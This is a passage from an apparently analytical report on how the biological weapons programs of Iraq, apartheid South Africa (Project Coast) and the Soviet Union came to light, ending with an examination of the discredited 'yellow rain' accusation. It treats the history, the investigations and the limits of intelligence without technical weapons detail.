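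Iraq kept the means to restart the program, although Kamel said that "nothing remained". It greatly expanded Al Hakam between 1992 and 1994. Two senior scientists recalled a 1993 speech in which Kamel promised that the weapons programs would resume and grow once the inspectors had gone. The Iraq Survey Group believed that Iraq gave up the biological program only in late 1995 or 1996, when its economy was close to collapse and another discovery would have ended its chance of relief from sanctions. The group found no direct evidence of a new military program after that, although it thought Iraq could have restarted a basic one within weeks or months.

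Investigators later learned some things that neither Kamel's UN interviewers nor the inspectors could have found out. A transcript from January 1991 shows Saddam choosing targets for the biological weapons, beginning with Israeli cities. In 1995 Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that the weapons were for retaliation if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. The transcript suggests that Saddam did mean them for an extreme emergency, but that he would have counted more than a nuclear attack on Baghdad as one.

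The investigators also discovered that Iraq's intelligence service had run laboratories around Baghdad that no UN inspector had known about. A small team there developed poisons for assassinations and tested them on people, who died. The tests apparently continued until the mid-1990s, while UNSCOM was working in the same city. The investigators found no evidence that the tests were connected with military weapons, but they could not establish everything the laboratories had done.

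Captured files also show how the regime reacted to Kamel's defection. One of them, *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service on the Defection* (1995), records officials discussing him on August 30, three weeks after he fled.

Other questions stayed open even after the regime fell. The group could account for the destruction of all 25 warheads but only 132 of the 157 bombs, and it was unsure that 157 was the right total. Several months after the war, scientists admitted that they had lied to the UN about where they had moved and destroyed the bulk agent in 1991, but their new account was still unclear. Rihab Taha said she had destroyed her cultures of the weapons microbes in early 1992, but nobody could verify this. Another official had kept some cultures until the investigators recovered them in 2003.

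## How South Africa's Project Coast came to light

South Africa's apartheid government negotiated its own end in the early 1990s, and many of the people who had worked on Project Coast stayed in the country and kept some of the project's papers. The program officially closed in 1995. In January 1997 detectives investigating a drug deal arrested the програm's former manager, Wouter Basson, and four trunks of project documents soon turned up at an associate's home. By then a general, a fraud office, several journalists and two foreign governments had each learned something about the program.

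### Two laboratories and one manager

Basson was a young military doctor in 1981, when the Defence Council sent him abroad to secretly gather information about other countries' chemical and biological warfare programs. He reported that these countries did their offensive research in civilian front organizations and used military laboratories only to turn the results into weapons. Gould and Folb (2000), in *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program*, point out that Western programs did not work this way, but South Africa modeled its program on his description. Chandré Gould, a researcher in Cape Town, and Peter Folb, a professor of pharmacology, had both worked on the later official investigation, so they knew the evidence well but were not detached from it.

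In 1982 the military set up two main companies, Delta G Scientific for chemical work and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories for biological work. Both looked like private firms but depended on military contracts, and from 1984 a third company passed them money from a secret defense account. Daan Goosen, Roodeplaat's first managing director, later testified that this arrangement let the scientists contact colleagues abroad freely and earn more than the military could pay. The companies could also buy materials that a military unit could not.

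Roodeplaat cost only about 12 million rand a year to run, or roughly $4 million at the 1992 exchange rate. In *Project Coast*, a book for a United Nations research institute, Gould and Folb (2002) found no evidence that the laboratory had made or stored large quantities of any agent. One of its tasks was to develop poisons that a post-mortem would not detect, and its scientists believed that covert units would use them to assassinate people. If such a poison worked, the victim's doctors would have no reason to suspect murder or the involvement of a state laboratory.

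Few people in the program knew much about it. The scientists learned only what they needed for their own work, and some who stepped out of line were threatened, even with death. A committee of senior officers approved the budgets, and General Daniel Knobel, the military's surgeon general from 1988, was the project's formal manager. Knobel testified that the committee did not want to know which people or countries Basson dealt with. The front companies' auditor said that only Basson knew what the project bought, what it cost and how it was used.

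This testimony was convenient for the senior officers, who could hardly be blamed for what they had not known. Basson's lawyers also used it to argue that his superiors had given him a free hand. Gould and Folb left open whether the testimony was true. If it was, a foreign agency could have recruited almost anyone in the program except Basson and still learned only a fraction of it.

### Poisonings, tear gas and newspaper stories

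Signs of the program appeared while it was still running. In 1989 someone used poison to try to kill the Reverend Frank Chikane, a church leader and opponent of apartheid. Late that year Dirk Coetzee, a former commander of a police death squad, told a South African newspaper that General Lothar Neethling, the head of the police forensic laboratory, had given him poison to use on captives. Neethling denied it, sued for defamation and eventually won.

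Police and soldiers also began using CR, a stronger tear gas than the usual CS, without telling the public. A health professional asked the authorities about it and got no answer. In January 1992, Mozambican troops came under what may have been a chemical attack. Gould and Folb think the substance could have been an incapacitating drug the project had bought, but they found no confirmation.

Investigative journalists established that a program existed and reported on the sale of its front companies. Readers could have taken the sale for ordinary corruption, since the buyers were the companies' own managers and staff.

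Outsiders could not tell from any of this what kind of program South Africa had. A poisoning did not prove that a state laboratory had made the poison. Coetzee could link poison to a police general, but he came from a police unit and his story did not lead anyone to the military's companies. When researchers for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, began looking into the subject in 1996, they had press clippings, a few intelligence reports and a list of activists who had been poisoned or might have been. According to the Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast*, they concluded from this only that the security forces "may" have used toxins. Former military operatives later confirmed that the security forces had used them.

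### De Klerk's inquiries

F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, in February 1990, and then began negotiating with it. *De Klerk shocked when Project Coast revealed as apartheid biological weapons programme* (James, 2026) reports that the new president was shocked to learn of the program and suspended those involved. But he had known something about it for years before the military dismissed Basson. Basson wrote him a briefing on Project Coast dated March 26, 1990. Gould and Folb's article places de Klerk's order to make no lethal chemical agents in the same month, although their later book puts it in March 1991. The briefing makes the earlier date more likely. De Klerk could still have been shocked later by claims that Basson was dealing in drugs and that covert units were poisoning people.

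Those claims came out of an inquiry into political violence. In 1992 de Klerk told General Pierre Steyn to investigate reports that a "third force" within the security services was stirring up violence to wreck the negotiations. Burglars then broke into Steyn's house and stole his computer, and someone kept constant watch from a car outside. General Kat Liebenberg advised Steyn, "Don't scratch where it does not itch." Basson reported to Liebenberg.

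Gould and Folb write that Steyn's report contained indications of drug trafficking by Basson and of assassinations with poison, but did not substantiate them. In response, the military dismissed Basson on March 31, 1993, but immediately rehired him for a year to take charge of closing the project.

The Office for Serious Economic Offences, a state body that investigated fraud, began a second inquiry, into the project's finances, in 1992, the year after the front companies were sold. The project's budget from 1987 to 1993 was 270 million rand, of which 70 million went to the privatization. Hennie Bruwer, a forensic auditor, spent seven years tracing the funds and wrote an 800-page report. He concluded that Basson had moved project money through a network of foreign companies that he secretly owned.

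Bruwer could draw on records outside the military's control, including some held by several foreign banks. An American court also ordered a lawyer who had helped run the companies to hand over his files. But a payment through a hidden company could be either theft or a secret purchase for the state. Basson said all the payments were for the state, and a judge later believed him. The accounts were better evidence of how the project hid its spending than of what its laboratories did.

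### Drums in the sea

In January 1993, when South Africa was about to sign a new treaty banning chemical weapons, the defense minister, Eugene Louw, ordered the project to destroy its stocks of incapacitating chemicals. At the end of the month, Basson reported that an air force plane had dropped them into the sea off Cape Agulhas.

Accounts of this flight contradict one another. The certificate of destruction lists more than a hundred drums and other containers, but the military intelligence officer who acted as a witness spoke of only 18. In 1997 the head of the air force put the number at about 20, and could find no flight plan or passenger list. Basson said the officer had taken samples from the drums at random, but according to the certificate, military intelligence had thought it better not to take any.

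Basson also told the management committee that American satellites had confirmed the flight. Gould and Folb write that he could not have known this, and that a satellite could not have shown what was in the drums. The judge at his trial accepted that the chemicals had gone into the sea. Gould and Folb doubt that all of them did, because four years later the police found Basson with ecstasy, one of the substances on the certificate.

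The biological side is even less well documented. Gould and Folb know of no document showing that anyone destroyed Roodeplaat's agents or its collection of cultures. Mike Odendaal, a microbiologist there, said he gave the cultures to his colleague André Immelman, believing Immelman would destroy them. Other scientists thought some of their colleagues might have taken cultures for their own research.

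### What Washington and London knew

On April 11, 1994, about two weeks before South Africa's first democratic election, the American and British ambassadors met with de Klerk. Princeton Lyman, the American ambassador, later said they were concerned that other states, particularly Libya, might acquire the program's information or recruit its scientists. He said they also thought South Africa's 1993 declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) understated the program's offensive side.

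Knobel described the meeting in a paper he prepared for Nelson Mandela that August. The ambassadors had said they were "fully aware" of the program's contents and extent. They asked for a full briefing for their experts, a public statement that the program was over and an investigation of any abuses. They also wanted Mandela to be told about the program. De Klerk agreed to inform Mandela after the election, but would not consider a public announcement before then. He called the research records a national asset and, at a second meeting on April 22, said he would not destroy them.

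Knobel doubted that the visitors knew as much as they claimed. He wrote that their scientists and intelligence services had no "real information on the content of the programme", and that they could name no case of abuse beyond those already in the newspapers. Both sides had an interest in what they said, because the ambassadors wanted de Klerk to think that hiding things was useless and Knobel was defending a program he had managed. The two governments knew about Basson's trips to Libya and knew enough to see that the declaration was misleading. If they had good sources inside Roodeplaat, they gave the South Africans no details from them.

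Gould and Folb conclude that American agencies had probably heard of the program before 1994, partly because Larry Ford, an American gynecologist, had dealings with the project and knew its scientists and facilities. They could not determine whether the US government had quietly tolerated the program or its intelligence services had failed to inform the officials who might have objected.

The project officer briefed the foreign experts over three days, giving them an overview of the program. During this time they also saw the biological laboratory, which was already in liquidation. A paper that may have served as the text for the briefing called the program defensive and said that South Africa would develop no biological weapons. The officials who had come to find out what Basson might be passing to other countries were therefore relying on a description from his own project.

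After the election the two governments waited for de Klerk to brief Mandela. When de Klerk still had not done so five days before the inauguration in May, the Americans alerted Thabo Mbeki, soon to be deputy president. Mandela received a short briefing a few days later and a fuller one in August. In January 1995 American and British officials approached the new government again. They asked for a credible declaration under the BWC, but Basson's travel was the hardest subject, according to Lyman.

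Basson was no longer working for the military, and his associates said his business in Libya, where he had consulted on a railway and hospitals, was purely commercial. The officials nevertheless agreed that the best way to control him was for the military to employ him again, as a cardiologist, and the cabinet reinstated him later that year. The talks had confirmed to two foreign governments and a new president that South Africa had had a program. But they were meant to stop the knowledge from spreading, and ordinary South Africans, including the victims, learned nothing from them.

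### A drug arrest and four trunks

The events that made the program public began when Grant Wentzel, a commodities broker who worked with Basson in a trading company, had money troubles and a colleague suggested that he sell ecstasy. Wentzel later testified that Basson gave him 100 capsules, which he sold for 4,000 rand, and that more deals followed. The police caught Wentzel, who agreed to help them trap his supplier and wore a recording device to a meeting with Basson. The narcotics bureau arrested Basson on January 29, 1997.

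Basson said the deal concerned rifles for Pakistan and he had not known about the drugs. The judge later found that he was not Wentzel's supplier. But Basson's lawyers conceded that the ecstasy in the trunk of his car came from the same batch as some found in the office of Delta G's chief researcher.

Some accounts say a CIA tip led to Basson's arrest. This is possible, since American officials had been worrying about his movements for years, but it remains unconfirmed. Wentzel's arrest and the police trap are enough to explain Basson's arrest without a tip.

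Shortly afterwards, investigators found the four trunks at the home of Samuel Bosch, a banker and associate of Basson. The trunks contained papers on the front companies' research and finances, technical reports from both laboratories and documents about the American and British approaches. The project's managers had decided in 1993 to copy all its technical records onto optical disks and destroy the paper. Basson denied that the trunks were his and said he had believed the documents had been destroyed. The judge accepted this as well.

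One especially damaging document was a list, headed with the Afrikaans word for "sales", of poisons and bacteria that Roodeplaat had supplied, some of them hidden in everyday items. Immelman later told the court that he had kept it as a record of what he gave to people Basson introduced to him, including members of the police. Knobel himself described some of the items as assassination weapons. Before the list emerged, investigators could only suspect that certain poisonings had a common source. The list showed that one state laboratory had supplied such weapons to the security forces, but it did not identify the victims.

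### The commission's hearings

At a secret briefing, Knobel and an official of the National Intelligence Agency told selected members of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the program had been defensive and no longer existed. The commission dates the briefing to 1996, while Gould and Folb place it after Basson's arrest. The commission treated the trunks as its first proof that there was more to the program than the two officials had said.

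The commission shared access to the papers with the fraud office, the prosecutors and the intelligence agency. Gould and Folb say the investigators had to read them in the agency's secure offices. The commission twice subpoenaed Basson to answer questions in private, but held off both times because the prosecutors feared for their criminal case and the intelligence agency said state security was at risk. When the full investigation began in early 1998, the commission had about four months left for all its investigative work.

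The commission could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed politically motivated crimes, but few insiders applied. By August 1997 it had identified only two applications connected with the program. One came from Jan Lourens, who had designed assassination devices. His application was vague but named people and front companies, and when investigators interviewed him, he named some of the scientists. A few of these cooperated willingly and others felt they had no choice, but most were afraid of public exposure, and many refused to talk or could not be found. Basson never applied for amnesty.

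Two weeks before the hearing, the Mandela government tried to keep it closed. It argued that testimony could help other countries make weapons and could damage relations with states that might have assisted the program. The commission refused to close the hearing, but it agreed to withhold technical papers and papers on the American and British approaches. It also let a government lawyer attend to prevent dangerous disclosures. These limits did not cover most of the documents, so the commission could make them public.

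The hearing opened in Cape Town on June 8, 1998. Seven of the eleven witnesses volunteered or agreed to testify. Basson and two former company directors argued that they should not have to testify because they expected criminal charges. Basson took the question to court and lost. The commission heard him on July 31, the last day of the hearing.

Scientists from Roodeplaat testified that they had expected covert units to use their untraceable poisons. This shifted some of the blame to the people who had received the poisons, but the scientists were also admitting their own part, and the sales list supported their testimony. Knobel insisted that nobody had ever considered developing an offensive biological capability, but Basson had listed offensive biological research among the project's aims in a paper that later became an exhibit at his trial.

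The commission found that Knobel and other commanders had been "grossly negligent" in approving work they did not understand, and called the science "pedestrian, misdirected, ineffectual and unproductive". This tempers the program's sinister reputation, but supplying an assassin does not require original research. Gould and Folb concluded that Roodeplaat, even without large stocks, had enough cholera and other bacteria to cause epidemics, and that someone had used a biological agent at least once to try to harm a whole community.

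According to Gould and Folb, no other country had made the people behind such a program account for it in public. Several of the scientists had kept their work secret even from their families. Some said afterwards that they felt relieved, and some found that colleagues no longer wanted to work with them.

### The trial and the medical council

Basson's criminal trial began in the Pretoria High Court in October 1999. Prosecutors had brought 64 charges, including murder, fraud and drug dealing. Judge Willie Hartzenberg soon dropped six of them, including one that concerned the use of biological agents in Namibia. He ruled that a 1989 amnesty covered acts by South African forces in Namibia, and that his court could not try crimes committed abroad, even if the accused had planned them in South Africa.

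The prosecution struggled most to connect Basson to particular killings. Scientists testified that they had made assassination weapons, and operatives testified that they had received them, but Basson denied any part in developing or passing on the weapons. Many witnesses were reluctant or hostile, and their accounts of long-past events sometimes conflicted. The judge believed soldiers who described murdering prisoners, but decided that, to protect themselves, they had falsely accused Basson of supplying the drugs. In June 2001 he acquitted Basson on 15 charges, including the attempted murder of Chikane. On April 11, 2002, after hearing 153 witnesses, he acquitted Basson on all the remaining charges.

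The prosecutors had argued in 2000 that Hartzenberg was biased and should step down. He refused, saying that the military had ordered Basson to develop offensive and defensive chemical and biological capabilities. The acquittal therefore did not clear the program. The judge's reasons for believing Basson about the money depended on accepting that the program had been a top-secret state project whose managers wanted results and asked no questions.

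No second trial followed. James blames "legal missteps, political caution, and evidentiary hurdles" in an article summarized in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Gould and Folb describe all three in their account of the trial and the months before it, although they finished their book before the final decision not to try him again.

The medical profession's case against Basson has lasted longer than Project Coast did. Complaints reached the Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA) around 2000, and its disciplinary inquiry began in 2007. The inquiry dismissed three of the six charges against him in January 2012, according to the HPCSA's *An update on the case of Dr Wouter Basson*, and found him guilty of unprofessional conduct in December 2013.

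The Health Professions Council of South Africa's disciplinary case against Basson never reached sentencing. Basson asked members of the panel to withdraw, alleging bias, and in 2019 a court ordered two of the three to do so. According to MedicalBrief, the judgment described the council's efforts as a "comedy of errors". The council lost its attempts to appeal and appointed a new committee in 2023, but Basson then asked the High Court to stop the case permanently. He argued that the events were 40 to 45 years old, that the criminal court had acquitted him, and that he had acted as a soldier under orders (Venter, 2026, *Why HPCSA wants Dr Wouter Basson hauled before disciplinary hearing*).

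In early 2026, the court refused to halt the disciplinary proceedings against Basson. Venter reports in *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson’s request to halt disciplinary proceedings* that it saw too little evidence of harm to him and thought the council should decide his fate. The ruling left Basson, then 75, to face the new committee. That September, human rights lawyers objected to a public event at which he was to present Project Coast. The Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *SALC condemns platforming of “Dr Death” and Project Coast abuses* (2026) said that the event appeared to celebrate his role and ignored the victims.

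### What South Africa declared and what is missing

South Africa had ratified the BWC in 1975, six years before it started Project Coast. The treaty's members exchange forms each year, one of which covers past offensive and defensive programs. After the United States and Britain approached the Mandela government in January 1995, it submitted a new declaration on this form. Gould and Folb compared the declaration with the program's documents and with what witnesses had told them.

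| Subject | South Africa's declaration | Evidence from documents and witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1987 to 1992 | 1983 to 1994 |
| Purpose | Defensive | Included poisons and bacteria for killing people |
| Reason | A biological threat to South African troops in Angola | No sign of such a threat |
| Roodeplaat's work | Not mentioned | Main biological research of the program |

The military had some grounds for fearing chemical weapons. According to Knobel, South African troops in Angola had captured Cuban vehicles with air filters, gas masks and nerve gas antidotes. The equipment might have justified buying protective gear, but it could equally have belonged to an army that feared a gas attack itself. It was not evidence of a biological threat. The project did not begin training troops in defense until 1988.

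South Africa repeated the same account in its declarations through 2000, two years after the scientists had testified publicly before the commission. The preface to Gould and Folb's book praises the government for its transparency. The commission and the courts deserve that praise, but Gould and Folb's own findings show that the ministries deserve less of it.

The fate of the records is also uncertain. Knobel testified that 13 optical disks with the project's technical data lay in a safe inside a larger safe, and that opening both required the president, Knobel and another officer. In 1995 the president's key passed to Mbeki. Gould and Folb could not establish what was on the disks, how many copies existed or whether the disks were real. Scientists from Roodeplaat told them that they had kept some of their reports instead of handing them in.

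The scientists' knowledge is harder to secure. Sometime after 1993 an intermediary introduced Lourens to a Syrian who was openly looking for documents or skills. Lourens said he could not supply documents, but he put a small group of Syrians in touch with Immelman. They met at a house in Johannesburg, where two of the visitors introduced themselves as a general and a retired general. Immelman said that nothing came of it. A former National Intelligence Agency official who had worked on weapons proliferation told Gould and Folb that the agency had not known about the contact. The American and British governments had been right to worry about recruitment, but rehiring Basson could not prevent the other scientists from being recruited.

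The extent of foreign help is unclear too. Basson claimed that Peter Regli, the head of Swiss intelligence, had worked with him on a secret purchase. Regli asked to testify once he had left office, but Hartzenberg declined to call him. Uhlig (2026), in *SA, Kazakhstan reveal sharply contrasting paths to biological weapons dismantlement*, argues that South Africa closed its program with too little openness and outside supervision, leaving doubts about materials, records and expertise. In Kazakhstan, foreign governments helped supervise the work. Nobody can now reconstruct from the papers what happened to the cultures at Roodeplaat, but an outside team there in 1993 could have recorded it.

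### Regime change and luck

The change of government only partly explains the exposure, because the new government mostly kept the program's secrets even though it had no part in the program's crimes. Mandela learned of the program in 1994, but the public heard little more for almost four years, and his officials then tried to keep the hearing closed. Besides wanting to avoid embarrassment, they knew little about the program and could not predict what the scientists would reveal.

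But the transition had also created a commission required to publish its findings, and courts willing to overrule both Basson and the state. After a judge closed Basson's bail hearing at the state's request, a press-freedom group won the release of the record. Under the old government, the police might still have arrested Basson for selling drugs, but the military would probably have taken back the trunks.

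Luck mattered most for the documents and the timing. If Wentzel had not needed money, the police might never have set their trap, and the commission would have had Steyn's unproven allegations, a list of suspected poisonings and an official assurance that the program had been defensive. Lourens might still have applied for amnesty, though the arrest may have encouraged him. The fraud office had been at work since 1992 and would probably have exposed some of the program's finances. It is much less likely that anyone would have found the sales list. If the trunks had turned up two years later, the commission would have finished its hearings, and only lawyers trying to convict or acquit Basson would have questioned the scientists.

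## Why satellites, intercepts and published sources rarely came first

Outsiders learned about the three programs in different ways, but at most stages they depended on people who had worked in a program, on inspectors or on papers that had been kept private.

| | Soviet Union | Iraq | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | About 1928; modern program 1971 | 1974 or 1975; restart in 1983 | 1981 |
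| First lead | Defense commissar's public boast, 1938; German questioning of prisoners of war, which reached American analysts by 1951 | Israeli and American intelligence warnings, 1989; underlying sources unclear | Former police commander's story in a newspaper, 1989; later press reports on the front companies |
| Confirmation | For Western officials, Pasechnik's defection, 1989; for the public, Yeltsin's admission, 1992 | Inspectors' findings and suppliers' sales records, which led to Iraq's admission, 1995 | For foreign officials, private government briefings, 1994; for the public, project papers and scientists' testimony, 1998 |
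| Years from start to confirmation | 61 for officials, 64 for the public (18 and 21 for the modern program) | About 20 (12 from the restart) | 13 for officials, 17 for the public |
| Full account | Defectors, former staff and memoirs; military institutes still closed | Iraqi disclosures after Kamel's defection, captured files and interviews after 2003; some bombs still missing | Hearings, a trial and project papers; fate of the cultures unknown |

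No cell in the table lists a satellite or an intercept, although either could have been the source of the first lead on Iraq, since it is unclear how the two governments came to suspect Salman Pak. Published sources appear twice in the row for first leads. Newspapers carried the Soviet boast of 1938, but it gave no hint of where the work took place. In South Africa, the newspaper printed what a former policeman had told it. Similarly, the first public report about Sverdlovsk came from an émigré magazine that was repeating informants' stories.

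The suppliers' records are the best evidence against the idea that only insiders expose programs. They were ordinary, unpublished business files that inspectors got by asking for them, not from a defector.

Smithson writes that Western agencies missed the signs of a program in Iraq, but in the Soviet case they "missed and discounted valid program indicators". Officials had too little evidence and disbelieved some of what they had.

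### Little to see, overhear or read

Biological weapons facilities have what Smithson calls "scant exterior visual signatures", meaning few features that a camera can see from above. At Stepnogorsk, the large Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, an analyst could have identified the bunkers, but the outsides of the other buildings didn't show that they held production lines and laboratories. The Soviet Union covered more than eight million square miles, so without a tip, an analyst had no good place to start searching photographs for an ordinary-looking factory.

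Seeing the equipment would not have settled much either, because most of it was dual use. In *Living Weapons*, Koblentz calls biological weapons "a notoriously difficult target for intelligence agencies", partly because offensive, defensive and civilian work overlap. British and American visitors to Obolensk in 1991 saw the fermenters up close but could not get their hosts to agree on what the equipment was for.

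A biological program may also need much less material than a chemical one, and so fewer trucks and storage sites for a satellite to photograph. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, pointed out that microbes reproduce inside the people they infect, whereas chemical agents are nonliving poisons. A biological program may need few people, too. Smithson estimates that Iraq's employed about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians, less than a hundredth of the Soviet total.

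Secrecy inside the programs made intercepts less useful because people referred to the weapons work in vague terms. Soviet leaders called it "special problems". Iraq used "special munitions" for both chemical and biological weapons, so an analyst who overheard an order to move some in January 1991 could not have told whether they were chemical or biological. Smithson thinks some of the soldiers who handled the munitions may not have known either.

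The same secrecy kept potential human sources quiet. Soviet managers told new scientists not to talk to colleagues in neighboring laboratories. In the late summer of 1991, Rihab Taha made Iraqi weapons scientists sign a document that made it punishable by death to reveal how far the program had got. Few people broke such rules, but those who did could explain what the euphemisms meant.

Soviet censors reviewed the press and also worked in the defense ministry, the KGB and the Academy of Sciences. Still, in the 1980s, reviews of Soviet scientific papers suggested that ministries other than defense were taking part in the weapons program, and American analysts came to agree, correctly, that the Soviet Union was trying to genetically engineer microbes. This was probably the best result that open-source intelligence produced in any of the three cases, but it persuaded few senior officials. Doug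 MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, said of the estimates from those years, "They went beyond the evidence too many times."

A lack of publications is harder to interpret than a published paper. Sergei Popov noticed that his former colleagues later published only a few "lousy, lousy papers", and took this as a sign that the old secrecy had returned. He may have been right, but Russian laboratories were very short of money in the 1990s, which could also explain why they published so little.

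### Few experts and strong expectations

Western governments had given biological weapons a low priority since 1969, and they still had few specialists when the defectors arrived. Ken Alibek recalled that his first American debriefers cared more about counting weapons than about the new research he described. A scientist from the US Army's infectious disease institute dismissed part of his account as "sheer fantasy". The debriefers did not understand why an army would want to alter microbes that were already deadly. Alibek said officials began to believe him only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the sessions.

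Popov had a similar complaint. When debriefers finally came to see him, they asked whether weapons knowledge might spread from four former Soviet facilities, but asked little about his own work. Smithson takes both stories from the men themselves, and the debriefers might tell them differently. But if the stories are roughly accurate, a shortage of experts weakened human intelligence as well as the analysis of photographs and papers.

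When evidence was thin, people relied on what they already believed. The "nuclear blindness" of Western officials was one example. Moscow could not believe that the United States would be foolish enough to give up its biological weapons and, according to *Nuclear Blindness*, regarded the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) as a "worthless piece of paper". Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in the Bangor Daily News, write that this mistake "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program.

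*The Tyranny of Experts* (Nordmann, 2008) argues more broadly that Germany, Japan, the United States, Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union built biological weapons between 1920 and 1948 largely because they misjudged what their enemies were doing, and that their intelligence agencies could not collect the information they most needed. Christopher Davis, who wrote *Nuclear Blindness*, supervised the dissertation, so the two works are not fully independent. Nordmann's argument suggests that a wrong accusation may help to start a real program elsewhere.

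American analysts first underestimated Iraq's biological weapons program and later overestimated it. Before the 1991 war, they missed its main production plant. In 2002, they stated with "high confidence" that the program was active and larger than it had been before that war, but Iraq no longer had an active program. By then Iraq had lied so often that even its true denials were hard to believe. Koblentz writes that every American allegation about Iraqi biological weapons activity before the 2003 invasion proved wrong.

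### Why nuclear programs are easier to find

A state needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build nuclear weapons, and making either takes a large plant or a reactor. Reactors give off heat, separating plutonium releases radioactive gas, and instruments thousands of miles away can detect the tremor from a test explosion. Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material and check it against the owner's records. This kind of accounting works much less well for microbes, because a laboratory can grow more from a culture that inspectors have already counted.

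Even so, instruments do not find everything. Tucker reports that Iraq passed off its large uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya as a site for testing electrical transformers. American analysts needed a human source to explain the enrichment magnets in their photographs, though the magnets were at least visible.

In satellite photographs, the equipment in Iraq's biological program was hard to tell apart from civilian equipment. A fermenter on the back of a truck might have been on its way to a brewery. *New Era Threat*, an article in the journal Middle East Policy, reports that UNSCOM spokesman Ewen Buchanan described the commission's biological work as the most difficult of the four fields, including nuclear weapons.

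### Yellow rain

A false positive is a harmless site, person or event mistaken for part of a weapons program. The infant formula plant at Abu Ghraib was probably one. Some false accusations are deliberate. During the Korean War, communist governments accused the United States of waging biological warfare, and Leitenberg (2019) concludes that they invented the charge and planted evidence for it. North Korea, China and the Soviet Union refused to allow an investigation on the ground.

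The American accusation known as "yellow rain" seems to have begun as a mistake. On September 13, 1981, Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, said in West Berlin that the Soviet Union had supplied mycotoxins (poisons made by molds) to its allies in Laos and Cambodia, and that these allies were using them against rebels. If so, Moscow was violating the BWC, which covers toxins.

Human sources supplied the first lead. Starting in the mid-1970s, Hmong refugees in Thailand described aircraft that released a poison, usually yellow, that fell like rain. The Hmong are a highland people of Laos who had fought for the CIA. Cambodian fighters told similar stories. Two American reports listed about 400 attacks between 1975 and June 1982. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker 2001) gives a claimed death toll of at least 6,500 in Laos alone.

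Refugees also handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots a few millimeters wide. Chester Mirocha's laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding trichothecenes, a family of mold poisons, in some of the samples and in the blood and urine of people who described attacks. A chemist at Rutgers University found the same poisons in a sample that ABC News had brought back. In February 1982 the American intelligence agencies conceded that they had no scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

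A month earlier, a scientist at Porton Down, the British defense laboratory, had examined one of the samples under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 samples and found the same thing every time. American officials then suggested that whoever made the weapon had deliberately added the pollen.

*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes the evidence against this explanation. Matthew Meselson, who also investigated Sverdlovsk, was the leading critic of the charge, so the paper presents one side's account, but it draws on many declassified telegrams. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf, whereas a manufactured product should have been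 uniform. When the critics described the spots to Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied Asian honeybees, he concluded that they were bee feces. Many of the pollen grains were hollow shells, as pollen is after a bee digests it.

Nobody yet knew whether bees could produce enough droppings at one time to look like rain. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee specialist saw great numbers of wild bees leave their nests near Chiang Mai and fly too high to be seen easily. Within minutes, hundreds of thousands of yellow droppings had fallen over an acre or more.

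Chinese scientists had already solved the same puzzle. In 1976 villagers in Jiangsu province reported a "yellow rain", and some thought aircraft had sprayed poison. Researchers from Nanjing University traced it to bees and published their finding in 1977, four years before Haig's speech. Western investigators did not learn of the article until 1983. People looking for Soviet weapons had no reason to search Chinese journals for work on bees.

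The laboratory evidence weakened too. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested 251 samples from the alleged attack sites and found no trichothecenes. British, French and Swedish defense laboratories found none in their samples. Meselson and Robinson suspect that the Minnesota laboratory contaminated its samples, since it had worked for years with larger amounts of the same poisons. They also cite a 1987 report from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center that listed positive results for 24 of 146 people sampled as unexposed controls. Critics had earlier suggested that the positive results came from moldy grain the villagers had eaten. Neither explanation has been proved.

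A joint team from the State and Defense departments questioned refugees again between 1983 and 1986. One man who had said he saw attacks admitted that he had only heard about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place and had never seen one. Earlier interviewers had asked leading questions, and their interpreters had picked out only refugees who said they were eyewitnesses. In 1985 the team reported that its information was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion. The government did not make this public.

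Defenders of the charge argued, among other things, that the poisons had broken down before the other laboratories tested for them. Tucker mentions a US Navy researcher who found that they disappeared from leaves in less than a week. But the sample with the highest reading was already seven months old when it reached Minnesota. British and American government chemists later found none of the poisons in their portions of it.

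Another reply was that bees had lived in the region for centuries, yet people reported poison only where communist armies were fighting rebels. But the villagers in Jiangsu had suspected poison without a war, and people who were also being bombed and were often ill had more reason to fear yellow drops from the sky. American officials also said that the reported attacks matched the dates of known military operations, but the joint team found that three families from one village could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months.

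The bees explain the yellow spots very well, but they don't rule out that people in Laos or Cambodia were exposed to a harmful chemical. Tucker leaves open the possibility that communist forces used an unidentified irritant. UN experts, whom Laos and Vietnam refused to admit, reported in 1982 that they could not call the allegations proven but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), from an American archive of diplomats' recollections, says that the UN found the charges false, which overstates that result. Still, no good evidence remains for what Haig alleged. Nobody recovered a contaminated shell or rocket, and CIA officers who questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers heard nothing about such weapons.

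Officials said they also had secret evidence, and press reports mentioned satellite images of fenced depots and intercepts that placed Soviet officers at them. The government never released this material. Even if it had, a fenced depot would have shown no more about its contents than the refrigerated bunkers in Iraq did.

The yellow rain case shows that human sources should not be trusted just because they often come first. The error began with refugees' accounts, and one laboratory's findings reinforced it. Other laboratories, a pollen specialist and more careful interviewers corrected it.

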